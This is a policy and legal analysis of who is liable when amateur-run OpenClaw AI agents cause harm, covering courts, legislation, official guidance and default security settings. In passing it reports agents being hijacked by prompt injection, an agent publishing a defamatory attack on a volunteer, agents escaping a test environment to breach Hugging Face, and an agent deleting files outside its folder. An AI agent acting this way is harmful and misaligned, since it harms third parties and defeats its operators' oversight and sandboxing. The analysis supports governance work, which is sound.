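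The last route attributes an agent's acts to its principal, the person it acts for. An employer is liable for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer was careful. The claimant must prove the employment relationship, the employee's wrong, and the wrong's connection to the job. Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* (2026) argues that OpenClaw closely fits the traditional idea of agency, because the operator sets a goal, the software chooses the means, and the results bind the operator.

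Holding operators liable for what their agents do works well for contracts. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly all US states have adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no human reviewed what they did. It works less well for torts. The Restatement of Agency treats a computer program as its user's instrument, not as an agent in the legal sense. An employer's liability depends on a wrong committed by the employee, and a program cannot commit one. Bloomberg Government notes that nobody can sue the software itself either.

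### Three operators

One operator may order an agent to harm someone, another may give an agent loose instructions and fail to check what it does, and an attacker may hijack a third operator's agent through prompt injection.

| Route | Ordered the harm | Loose instructions, did not look | Agent hijacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Liable, if the order can be proved | Not liable | Not liable, though the attacker is |
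| Recklessness | Liable | Liable only if something had already gone wrong or the danger was obvious | Liable only if the operator knew of the weakness and left it open |
| Negligence | Liable | Often liable, if a cheap precaution would have prevented the harm | Depends on how much access the agent had and whether the attack was foreseeable |
| Strict liability, if a legislature created it | Liable | Liable | Probably liable, unless the statute excuses attacks by strangers |
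| Attribution to the principal | Liable | Liable for most contracts, uncertain for torts | Uncertain, because the agent was no longer acting for the operator |

An operator who ordered the harm has no serious legal defence, but the evidence is on that operator's own machine. If a party deletes messages to keep them from the other side, an American federal court can tell the jury to presume that they were damaging to that party. This presumption might not have helped Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib volunteer, because he had asked for the agent to be shut down, and the operator could have given that as the reason for any deletion.

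Most amateurs who cause harm are probably inattentive. MJ Rathbun's operator denied ordering or reading the attack on Shambaugh, and if that is true, a defamation claim would depend on whether Shambaugh is a public figure. A private person generally has to prove at least negligence, while a public figure has to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the US Supreme Court held that recklessness here means actually having serious doubts about whether the statement is true. An operator who never read the post had no such doubts, so paying less attention gives operators a better defence against claims by public figures.

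If an agent is hijacked, the operator will argue that a stranger's crime caused the harm, and courts often accept this unless the crime was foreseeable. They have long disagreed about whether a driver who leaves the keys in a car must pay for a thief's crash. The warnings in OpenClaw's documentation make an attack easier to foresee, but the claimant would still need to identify a precaution that would have prevented it. The parent with the school alert would have a strong defense if the agent could only read mail from the school, and a much weaker one if it could also write to everyone in the address book.

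### California's rule against blaming the AI

California bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, which is an operator's most natural excuse. The rule, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, comes from AB 316, which was signed in October 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. It has no exception for private individuals, so it applies to hobbyists as well as companies.

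AB 316 settles only part of the liability question. According to California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), no defendant was known to have successfully used the excuse that an AI acted on its own. The analysis cites a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02. Business groups objected that the bill might exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved, and legislators amended it in September 2025 to let defendants contest causation, foreseeability and others' share of the blame.

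In California, an inattentive operator therefore cannot use the defence that the agent decided for itself, but can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the decision. The claimant has to prove negligence under the existing general rule. An operator whose agent was hijacked can also blame the attacker, because that defence rests on another person's fault, not on the agent's autonomy.

### What European law leaves out

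The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems in advance, with duties and fines, and leaves compensation mostly to other laws. *Article 2* exempts people who use AI "in the course of a purely personal non-professional activity" from the duties of deployers, the Act's name for those who use AI systems under their own authority. The definition of a deployer also excludes them. *Recital 13*, part of the Act's official explanation, acknowledges that using a system may affect other people, but the exemption applies whether or not it does. An operator who runs an agent for a business does not get this exemption.

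The scope of "purely personal" is open to argument. EU data protection law has a similar exemption for household activities, and in *Lindqvist* (2003) the EU's Court of Justice held that it did not cover a woman who had posted details about fellow church volunteers on a public web page. If courts read the AI Act the same way, an agent that publishes an attack on a stranger might fall outside its exemption. *Lindqvist* may matter more for compensation, because data protection law lets people claim for distress as well as financial loss. A European in Shambaugh's position could argue that the operator was responsible for the agent collecting and publishing his personal information.

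The Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products without proof of fault. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends this rule to software, for products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, so prompt injection would be a poor excuse for a defective agent. The directive's recitals add that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

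The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to the recitals, software from a non-profit organisation is normally exempt unless the organisation supplies it commercially, for example for a price or in return for personal data that it uses for purposes such as advertising. The OpenClaw Foundation seems to be exempt, because it gives the software away and its installation count stores no identifiers. An amateur operator is not liable under the directive either. Someone who builds a product for their own use counts as a manufacturer, but can escape liability by showing that they never put it on the market or into service, both of which require a commercial activity.

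If an agent deletes a neighbour's family photographs from a shared folder, the neighbour's chance of compensation depends on which software the operator installed. If the agent was a commercial service such as Meta's Muse, the neighbour could claim from the company by proving a defect, the loss and the link between them. If it was a self-hosted copy of OpenClaw, the neighbour would have to prove that the operator was negligent under national law or that the language model was defective, since a paid model is a commercial product.

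Many harms that agents cause would not count in either case. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data that the victim does not use professionally. Purely financial loss, breaches of privacy, discrimination and damage to reputation do not trigger liability by themselves. The Malaysian model in the MoltMatch case would get no compensation under the directive for the use of her photographs, though data protection law or image rights might help her.

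The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive would have made fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered AI providers to hand over evidence and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the damage. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* reports that the Commission expected no agreement among governments. The directive would have given amateurs' victims only limited help, because the presumption would have applied to a private user only if that person had materially interfered with the system's operation, or had failed to set its operating conditions when required and able to do so.

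Claims based on fault therefore remain a matter of national law. Verfassungsblog (2025) points out that European countries differ in their rules of evidence and in when they require proof of fault, so similar cases can end very differently. The victim of an amateur's agent usually has a claim in principle, but lacks the logs and often doesn't know who has them.

### The American bills of autumn 2026

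The Trump administration has embraced liability as an alternative to new AI rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that legal experts doubt existing law is strong enough and that it is unsettled whether users share responsibility for what they tell a model to do. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, was written for humans and requires proof of intent. Quoted in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), the law professor Gabriel Weil warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

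Much of the new activity in Congress followed a breach of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. About 1,200 of OpenAI's own agents carried out the breach after breaking out of a test environment, and no amateur was involved. On September 29, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced a bill he is sponsoring with the Democrat Chris Murphy. On October 1, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that they had introduced it. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the hacking law so that both operators and developers could face criminal charges and civil claims when an agent hacks a computer.

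News accounts differ on when the bill would make operators liable. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that users would be liable for reckless deployment. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese summary, describes liability for operators who know that their agent will recklessly cause damage or loss. A beginner who connects an agent to everything and leaves it unattended might be reckless, but rarely knows that it will hack anyone. A knowledge requirement would therefore exclude most amateurs and leave the bill aimed at criminals and careless companies.

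Developers would face a lower threshold for liability. According to 葉, they would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of it. Almost any agent that can run commands on a computer has some capacity to hack, so volunteers who maintain a framework could be liable if the bill's definition of a developer includes them.

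The other proposal would not make operators liable. On October 7, the Democratic representative Lori Trahan released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Stanciuc describes it as making developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, a standard called strict liability. It is a discussion draft, which legislators circulate for comment before formally introducing a bill. Neither proposal has become law.

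An earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, directly addressed the choice between holding developers and deployers liable. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that deployers could be liable for misusing or modifying a system without authorisation, but could ask a court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and solvent. This makes sense when a large company develops the product. Volunteer software may have no such developer, so the operator might still have to face the claim.

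### When liability works badly

Liability lets people choose their own precautions and makes them pay afterwards for any harm they cause, whereas regulation tells them beforehand what to do. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that regulation has the advantage when the authorities understand the risk better than the people creating it, when those people could not pay for the harm, or when they would probably escape a lawsuit. Liability costs less to administer because courts get involved only after something has gone wrong.

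The argument about information only partly fits amateur operators. The parent with the school alert knows better than any official what the alert is worth and what is in the inbox. But the parent probably doesn't know how likely an injection attack is, while security researchers and OpenClaw's maintainers do. Officials could sensibly require a few general precautions, such as approval before an agent sends money, without deciding which tasks are worth doing.

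Shavell analysed defendants who cannot pay in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a precaution costs c and lowers the probability of an accident from p₀ to p₁. The accident would do harm L, and the operator has assets y. A self-interested operator takes the precaution if

under strict liability: c < (p₀ − p₁) × min(L, y)

under negligence: c < p₀ × min(L, y)

The term min(L, y) is the smaller of the harm and the operator's assets, because a court cannot collect more than the operator owns. Negligence gives a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, because a careful operator pays nothing under negligence but still pays for the remaining accidents under strict liability.

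In an invented case, a $500 precaution halves a 2% chance of doing $100,000 of damage. It is worth taking because it prevents $1,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, only operators with more than $50,000 have a financial reason to take it, and under negligence the threshold is $25,000. Both figures assume that every victim finds the operator and wins. If only one in ten does, even a millionaire can expect to save only $200 by being careful under negligence and $100 under strict liability, so no operator has a financial reason to spend the $500 under either standard.

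Many amateurs have assets below such thresholds. In a Federal Reserve survey for 2024, only 63% of American adults said they would cover an unexpected $400 expense entirely with cash or its equivalent. Operators may also be able to clear their debts through bankruptcy. Under American law, debts for "willful and malicious" injury survive bankruptcy, but the Supreme Court held in *Kawaauhau v. Geiger* (1998) that this rule does not cover injuries caused by negligence or recklessness. Bankruptcy might therefore release operators who merely failed to check on their agent, though not those who ordered the harm. Shavell also noted that people with little to lose have little reason to buy liability insurance, which is one argument for making it compulsory.

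The judgment-proof problem matters most for rare disasters, such as an agent that disables a clinic's computers. Many operators could pay for a lost gym booking or a few deleted files. Small harms better fit Shavell's remaining condition, that the wrongdoer might escape suit, because victims rarely sue over them. His reasons why a wrongdoer might escape include harm spread thinly over many people and difficulty in identifying its source. Small claims courts reduce the cost of suing, and California's hear claims by individuals of up to $12,500, but the claimant needs to know whom to sue.

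Shavell thought regulation and liability often work best together. But if nobody knows who the operators are, a rule that requires them all to install updates is hard to enforce for much the same reason that they are hard to sue. His argument is therefore stronger for rules that take effect before an agent starts running, or that companies can apply to operators, than for fines that officials have to collect from operators one by one.

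### What happened when record companies sued individuals

The American record industry tried suing a scattered, pseudonymous population. In September 2003, its trade association, the RIAA, brought its first 261 cases against people who had shared music files online. By December 2008, when it announced an end to the mass lawsuits, it had taken legal action against about 35,000 people. Most settled for roughly $3,000 to $5,000. The very few who went to trial risked far more, and a court eventually ordered Jammie Thomas-Rasset to pay $222,000 for 24 songs.

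Attribution was difficult even for the record industry, which had plenty of lawyers. File-sharing programs displayed users' IP addresses but not their names. In December 2003, an appeals court ruled that the industry could not use a quick copyright subpoena to get names from the internet provider Verizon, so the record companies filed John Doe suits instead. They also mistakenly sued a 66-year-old sculptor over songs on a program that could not run on her Macintosh, then dropped the case. Another early target was a 12-year-old girl in New York, whose mother settled for $2,000.

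The suits had an effect at first. In surveys by the Pew Research Center's internet project, the share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% in spring 2003 to 14% late that year. Some of the fall may have come from people who still downloaded music but wouldn't admit it while others were being sued for it. By February 2004, the share was back up to 18%. BigChampagne, a company that measured traffic on the file-sharing networks, found that the number of simultaneous users roughly doubled between the start of the suits and mid-2005.

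*Impact of Legal Threats on Online Music Sharing Activity* (Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues, 2006), the best study of individual behaviour, tracked more than 2,000 file-sharers. It found that legal threats reduced sharing, and that people who shared many files reacted differently from those who shared few. Plenty of music was still available. Pew's 29% represented about 35 million adults. Spread across that group, the RIAA's cases over five years gave each person about a one in a thousand chance of facing legal action. With a $4,000 settlement, the expected cost was about $4.

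In most ways, suing agent operators looks harder than suing file-sharers. The record companies were wealthy and could bring thousands of similar cases, and copyright law let them claim at least $750 a song without proving any loss. An agent's victim is usually one person with one complaint, who has to prove the damage. But a careless operator may only have to change a setting to comply, whereas file-sharers had to give up free music. A few widely reported judgments might persuade many amateurs to comply, at least for a while.

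After suing individuals for five years, the RIAA gave up on mass lawsuits and instead asked internet providers to warn customers and, in some cases, restrict their service.

### Moving liability to the maintainers

If operators are hard to sue, a legislature could make the framework's maintainers liable instead. Maintainers understand the software better than its users do, and a single change to the code can protect everyone who installs the next version. OpenClaw's maintainers might stop letting the agent run commands without approval if they had to pay for the results. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted by Stanciuc, made a more general version of this argument to Congress, saying that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". According to Roll Call, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm encouraged Congress at the Senate hearing in September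 to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

Fairness to victims also supports the idea. Software licences usually disclaim responsibility for damage, but Shambaugh never accepted OpenClaw's licence. It seems reasonable to charge the project, which chose how the software would behave, rather than a stranger who gained nothing from it.

These arguments depend on the developer being a company with revenue. OpenClaw is free, and many of its contributors are presumably unpaid. A volunteer who fixes a bug gains almost nothing and could lose their savings if a court later traced some harm to the change. It would be sensible for volunteers to stop contributing, which could make the software less safe because they also find and repair its security flaws.

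Open-source organisations made this case while the EU was drafting its Cyber Resilience Act, a law on security duties for software makers. ITPro's *"Ill-informed" EU lawmakers risk blurring the definition of open source* reports that the Linux Foundation and others warned of a "chilling effect" if developers could be liable for vulnerabilities. OpenForum Europe (2023) describes fears that just publishing code would bring legal duties and the risk of fines. Lawmakers responded by excluding open-source software that its makers do not monetise. The groups that gave these warnings had an interest in the outcome, though the incentive they described is plausible. Because lawmakers changed the text, nobody found out how many volunteers would have left.

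California's AB 316 illustrates a milder approach. It covers people who "developed" or "modified" an AI system, so a volunteer cannot blame the agent either, but a claimant must still prove the volunteer was negligent. The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 may go further and shield unpaid contributors to some non-profits from claims of ordinary negligence. The Act does not protect the organisation itself, so a victim could sue a foundation without threatening each contributor. But a foundation with a small paid staff may be unable to pay a large judgment, and the prospect of one could scare off donors.

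A developer who fears a lawsuit can republish OpenClaw under a pseudonym, so heavy liability for known maintainers might also shift development to people whom victims cannot find and who may be less careful about security.

The EU's directive offers a compromise. If a company builds free code into a commercial product, victims can claim against the company for defects in the code, but not against the volunteers who wrote it. A company selling a ready-made OpenClaw service could test the code, charge its customers for the risk and decide which features to leave out. People who install the free version themselves would be unaffected, and anyone harmed by their agents would still have to find them before making a claim.

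## Official warnings, guidance and bans on use

A government can address operators before any harm occurs and without knowing who they are, whereas a lawsuit starts after the harm and requires a victim who can find the operator. The government can advise everyone who runs an agent, give orders to people it already controls, such as civil servants and state bank staff, or ban the software for the whole population.

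| Measure | What the state needs to enforce it | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Nothing, but operators have to notice it, understand it and be able to follow it | Anyone who reads it, though nobody has to comply |
| Rules for a group the state controls | A list of staff, control over office computers and networks, and the power to discipline | Members of the group, mostly while they are at work |
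| General ban | A way to find the software in private homes or to block every source of it | Everyone on paper, probably few people in practice |

Rules for staff are easy to enforce because an employer can notice a breach, identify who did it, reach that person and discipline them. A state bank, for example, can scan the computers it owns, see who was logged in and dismiss that person. But amateur operators don't run their agents as part of a job, so these rules mostly don't apply to them.

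A general ban would cover amateurs, but the police would have to find them. An agent that uses a paid model sends the provider encrypted traffic much like an ordinary chatbot user's, and one that runs an open-weight model at home may not contact a provider. A government could order websites to stop offering OpenClaw, but anyone with a copy could still share it.

Italy came close to testing a general ban in 2023, when its data protection authority took action against ChatGPT and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the GitHub output of programmers in Italy with that of programmers in other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for getting around blocks increased. Users turned to these tools within days, even though the ban targeted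 a single company that cooperated. China has tried to restrict software on private computers, and its police occasionally fine people for using unapproved virtual private networks, yet many people still use them. No government appears to have banned private individuals from running OpenClaw.

### China's warnings and subsidies

In early February 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology warned that badly configured copies of OpenClaw could expose users to cyberattacks and data leaks. In March, Bloomberg reported that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices against installing it on office computers. Some notices banned the software, and others required staff to get approval. Several organisations told employees who had already installed it to report it for a security check.

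Some restrictions went beyond office computers. Certain employees could not install OpenClaw on personal phones that used the office network, and one of Bloomberg's sources said a ban covered the families of military personnel. No employer can inspect a spouse's home computer for the army, so the army can enforce such a ban only by threatening the soldier's career, and only if it learns of a violation.

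CNCERT, China's national computer emergency response team, warned in March that OpenClaw's default security settings were weak. It told users to keep the control interface off the public internet, isolate the software, avoid storing passwords as plain text, and turn off automatic updates for skills but keep OpenClaw itself up to date. An update to a skill can introduce malicious code, while an update to OpenClaw often fixes a security flaw. A beginner who doesn't know this could easily turn off the wrong updates.

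The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, published a manual on safely "raising lobsters", the Chinese nickname for running OpenClaw. It told users to check whether their agent's control interface was exposed, whether the agent had more permissions than it needed, and whether its plugins came from a trustworthy source. Later in March, the government publicised separate guidance for users, cloud companies and developers, advising ordinary users to install OpenClaw on a dedicated device or virtual machine, not to run it with administrator rights, and to keep private data away from it. Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team issued advisory on secure deployment* dates CNCERT's advisory to April 17, more than two months after Chinese agencies began issuing warnings.

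TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, drafted a guide for individual users of open-source agents, covering everything from installation to removal. Removal needs its own instructions because the passwords and access keys the operator gave the software still work after it is deleted. Anyone who copied them can use them until the operator changes or revokes them. Such guides are voluntary. Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines for deployment* describes the guidelines the committee issued on July 1 as directed at organisations that deploy or use agents.

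While the central agencies were warning people about OpenClaw, some local governments were promoting it. Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, published draft measures in March to subsidise projects built on OpenClaw, and encouraged companies to install it for people for free. A high-tech zone in Wuxi also offered support. At Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen, hundreds of people queued for engineers to set up OpenClaw on their computers. Free installation opens the software to many beginners who would have struggled to set it up themselves. It might also have been a good opportunity to apply the central agencies' advice, because an engineer can restrict the software's permissions during setup, which a beginner reading a manual may not manage.

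### Whether the May 2026 Opinions bind anyone

On May 8, 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other central bodies issued China's first national policy on agents, the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. Accounts of its legal force differ. Xinhua calls the document guidelines in *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). Meng argues in *Innovation & Regulation as Inseparable Objectives* that it gives companies clear boundaries and "enforcement bases". Zhao lists the agent rules in *China's new AI rules* among three developments introduced in July 2026, and some accounts give July 15 as the date the Opinions take effect.

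The Chinese wording suggests that this is a policy document without legal penalties. Its title calls it an 意见 (*yijian*, "opinion"), a type of document that, under China's rules on official documents, sets out views on important questions and ways of handling them. The opening paragraph, which Sinocism prints in Chinese and English, describes the document as a way to implement the State Council's "AI+" policy. A ministry that wants to bind the public normally issues 规定 ("provisions") or 办法 ("measures") with a stated start date. China's Administrative Penalty Law does not let documents below that level create penalties, so officials cannot fine anyone for breaching the Opinions alone. The translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* contains no start date, penalty clause or duty on private users.

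Meng gives July 15 as the start date of a different document, the Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic Interactive AI Services. These regulate companies that offer chatbots with human-like personalities and, as "measures", are binding on them. The two documents were probably confused because they came out close together and both deal with emotional dependence on AI.

The Opinions still matter within the Chinese state. The lawyer Wang Xinrui sees them as aimed at governments, public institutions, state firms and major platforms, according to *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, a summary of an analysis by the Chinese magazine Caixin. These bodies have good reason to follow central policy even if they don't face fines. In sensitive sectors, regulators will decide where agents may operate and can require filing, testing and product recalls under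 existing law. For lower-risk uses such as entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. Meng's "enforcement bases" must therefore come mostly from other laws.

A private person who runs free software at home has no duties under the Opinions. Users appear in them mainly as people to protect, with a right to know what an agent decides and to have the final say. The Opinions call for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may make alone. A company selling a booking agent could build these boundaries into its product, so the agent must ask before cancelling anything. Nobody is responsible for building them into a copy of OpenClaw that its operator has altered. A product recall would also not reach copies people have already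 installed.

Other Chinese laws still apply to private operators. Breaking into a computer is illegal even if an agent does it. But the Personal Information Protection Law exempts individuals who handle data for personal or family affairs, much as European law does. China's rules on generative AI mainly regulate those who offer a service to the public, so someone who opens a home agent to strangers might fall under them. Meng notes that it is less clear who is responsible when an agent is installed locally, because the maker of OpenClaw does not provide the model that the agent uses.

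The Opinions also promote agents. They list 19 areas of application, encourage work on open-source frameworks and propose exploring a platform for agents' digital identities. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) cites a national target, set in August 2025, of more than 70% adoption of agents and similar applications by 2027. This target gives the government little reason to discourage people from using agents, though it wants them to do so more safely.

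### Singapore's advice to individuals

On May 14, Singapore's digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), published *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study that draws on the experience of government agencies and companies including Grab, Microsoft and Tencent. IMDA advises individuals not to use the open-source version for financial transactions or sensitive personal data. It also advises them to run OpenClaw on a separate device or cloud server, give it its own accounts, and use several agents with narrow tasks instead of one with access to everything.

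Following this advice, the parent with the school alert would use a spare computer and a new email account, and forward only the school's messages to that account. This would keep most of the benefit and greatly reduce what a hijacked agent could steal. IMDA also recommends requiring human approval before irreversible actions and, where possible, enforcing this in the software, not just the prompt. It suggests testing this by asking the agent to "clean up the folder" and checking that it shows a preview and waits for approval before deleting anything.

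Much of the remaining advice is too difficult for an amateur to follow. IMDA gives individuals and companies the same list of more than two dozen recommendations, including a central proxy that inspects every outgoing connection and a separate service that supplies passwords so the agent never holds them. It also sensibly advises against leaving an agent unsupervised for extended periods, especially when it can run commands or use accounts, although much of OpenClaw's appeal is that it can run unsupervised.

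IMDA recommends moving OpenClaw's logs to a permanent folder, because by default OpenClaw keeps them in a temporary one that the computer clears every time it restarts. This could help victims as well as operators by preserving evidence of who ordered what, as long as the operator didn't delete it.

IMDA accepts that an assistant needs broad access to be useful, and that this makes leaks and unexpected actions more likely. It mainly argues that users should accept this risk deliberately, not by overlooking default settings. This is a good standard for harm to the operator. But a document on a regulator's website can do little to make users decide deliberately, because someone who overlooks a default will probably overlook the document too. The installer could show every user the choice.

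A deliberate decision also doesn't protect people who had no part in it. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun had already isolated it and given it separate accounts, but it still published a post attacking Scott Shambaugh. Requiring the operator to approve every post before publication might have prevented this. IMDA lists external communications among the actions that need approval, but only when the agent sends them on behalf of an organisation.

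### European warnings

In February 2026, the Dutch data protection authority warned that agents such as OpenClaw could be a Trojan horse for attackers. It urged people and organisations not to use them on systems that hold sensitive data, such as passwords, financial records or identity documents. The authority can fine a company that ignores data protection law, but it is harder for it to act against most private operators because the law exempts purely personal or household activities.

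The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium issued a narrower warning that month about a specific flaw and told users to install the patch immediately. According to Zheng and colleagues, OpenClaw accepted a gateway address from a web link and connected to it without asking. If an operator merely opened an attacker's link, the attacker could obtain the access token, take full control of the agent and run programs on the operator's computer.

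The Belgian warning was easier to follow because it named one action and people could tell when they had completed it. The Dutch warning covered far more risks, including undiscovered flaws, but operators had to work out which of their files were sensitive and whether the agent could reach them.

Official warnings may also matter in court, because a claimant suing an amateur operator for negligence can cite a warning even if the operator never saw it. This helps only victims who can find the operator.

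### Whether advice changes behaviour

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how operators updated, configured or used their agents before and after an official warning. The available evidence about OpenClaw is much weaker. China Briefing's *China Agentic AI OpenClaw Boom* (2026) still described a surge in mid-April, a month after the Chinese restrictions. Capelouto's *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (2026) reports that by September 1, enthusiasm in China had faded and the United States had more instances.

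The warnings may have contributed to this change, but so may boredom, the cost of running an agent, or a move to Chinese companies' own versions. Counts of running copies based on internet scans can also overstate a fall in use, because they miss operators who followed the advice to hide the control interface.

Studies of older security problems give a better idea of how operators might respond to warnings. In 2014, after the discovery of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, Zakir Durumeric and colleagues emailed some administrators of vulnerable servers before others. In the first group, 39.5% installed the fix, compared with 26.8% of those not yet emailed. The warnings helped, but most recipients still did not install the fix, even though many were presumably professionals.

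The closest evidence on amateurs comes from *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, a 2019 study by Orçun Çetin and colleagues. An internet provider tried different ways of notifying 220 home customers whose cameras, recorders and similar devices carried the Mirai malware. Emails had no observable effect compared with sending nothing. When the provider restricted customers' internet access and showed them instructions for cleaning the device, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days. Between 58% and 74% of infections disappeared without any notice, so the restriction did not account for all of the 92%. Still, the result suggests home users act on advice much more often when they can't ignore it.

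That method may not transfer easily to agents. An internet provider can detect an infected camera because it attacks other machines, whereas an agent with too many permissions can look normal to the provider. The provider could scan for exposed control interfaces and notify the customers who have them, but it would miss an agent like the one reading the school emails, which could leak them without a public interface.

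Ignoring advice can also be reasonable. The Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley calculated in 2009 that if every American internet user spent a minute a day checking web addresses for signs of fraud, the time would be worth about $15.9 billion a year. He estimated direct losses from such fraud at about $60 million a year. This argument applies well to reading an agent's logs every day, but much less to a one-time settings change that takes two minutes, or to cases where the harm falls on strangers.

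Operators also struggle to tell which advice matters most. Elissa Redmiles and colleagues collected 374 distinct pieces of online security advice for a 2020 study, and the experts they consulted placed 118 of them among the top few things they would recommend to users. An amateur faces much the same problem with IMDA's list, three Chinese agencies' instructions and OpenClaw's own documentation.

Almost all the official guidance tells operators to update the software. But in a 2015 study by the Google researchers Iulia Ion, Rob Reeder and Sunny Consolvo, 35% of security experts and only 2% of other users named installing updates among their most important security habits. Keeping OpenClaw up to date is unusually demanding. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) counts 602 published security advisories for the project between January 31 and May 15, nearly six a day. IMDA reports that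 more than 100 of the flaws catalogued by late April were rated "high" severity and more than ten "critical".

No home user can read six advisories a day and decide which are urgent. Users can act on a warning about a single flaw, like the Belgian one, but a general instruction to stay up to date probably works only if the software updates itself.

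## Safe default settings

A default is the setting that applies unless the operator changes it, and a safe default limits the damage an agent can do when the operator does nothing. An operator who never reads an advisory still runs OpenClaw with permissions mostly chosen by someone else. Safe defaults work even for careless or anonymous operators, because nobody has to find these operators first.

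The sandbox shows how a safe default differs from a warning, an option and a fixed limit. With a warning, the operator would learn during installation that the agent can delete files. With an option, the operator could turn a sandbox on. With a safe default, the sandbox runs from the start, but the operator can turn it off. With a fixed limit, the operator couldn't turn it off. Open-source software can't really contain a fixed limit, because anyone can edit the code, but other people's computers can impose one. For example, if a mail provider refused to delete more than 50 messages an hour, no setting in OpenClaw could override that limit.

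OpenClaw combines warnings, optional protections and safe defaults. *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz's study for the security company Bitsight, describes users clicking through the installer's stern warnings just to get the software running. The sandbox is optional. On an ordinary computer, the control page safely defaults to accepting only local connections. The rule closest to a fixed limit is that the gateway will not start on a network without some form of authentication.

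### Seven settings and what they cost

| Setting | Default in autumn 2026 | What the safer setting prevents | What it costs the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network binding | Local only on an ordinary computer, open in a container | Strangers reaching the control page | Opening the page from elsewhere takes extra software |
| Authentication | On, with a random token | Anyone who reaches the page giving the agent orders | Keeping a token and pairing each device |
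| Sandbox | Off | A mistaken or hijacked agent reaching the whole computer | More to install, and some tasks fail |
| Approval of commands | Off | Deletions and other acts the operator never wanted | Interruptions, and night-time tasks that wait |
| Storage of secrets | Mostly files in the operator's home folder | Other programs, or a tricked model, giving away passwords | Setting up a password vault |
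| Logging | Conversations saved on the computer | Loss of the evidence of who ordered what | A readable copy of private conversations |
| Automatic updates | Off when the feature arrived in February | Attacks on flaws that already have a fix | Updates that break a working agent |

Some of these defaults require almost no effort from the operator. The parent with the school alert talks to the agent through Telegram, and the gateway connects out to Telegram, so nobody has to open the control page to the internet. Setup also creates the random token automatically.

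The sandbox takes more work to set up because it usually runs on Docker, a program that many amateurs have never installed. It has three modes: off, one that isolates everything except the operator's main session, and one that isolates every session. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the gateway always runs outside the sandbox, as does any tool the operator has allowed to bypass it. A Docker guide in openskynet, a copy of OpenClaw under another name, describes a script that sets the sandbox to "off" if sandbox setup fails. This keeps the agent working, but a beginner who tried to use the sandbox could end up without it.

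In October, Parvez Mohammed tested OpenClaw 2026.9.3 on a Mac mini with the sandbox off. ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026) reports that the agent read, changed and deleted files outside its working folder, though it refused one request to create a file there. This was a single test with a very small model. OpenClaw's own audit command had already marked the combination of web access and no sandbox as critical, but operators see that finding only if they know to run the audit.

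Requiring approval before irreversible acts is probably the setting that matters most to people other than the operator. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* lists five modes for commands, from blocking all to running all. The other three run only commands on a list, ask the operator about commands not on the list, or have an automatic reviewer decide and pass doubtful cases to a human. OpenClaw's documentation recommends the automatic reviewer for coding agents, but the default on the operator's own computer is to run every command.

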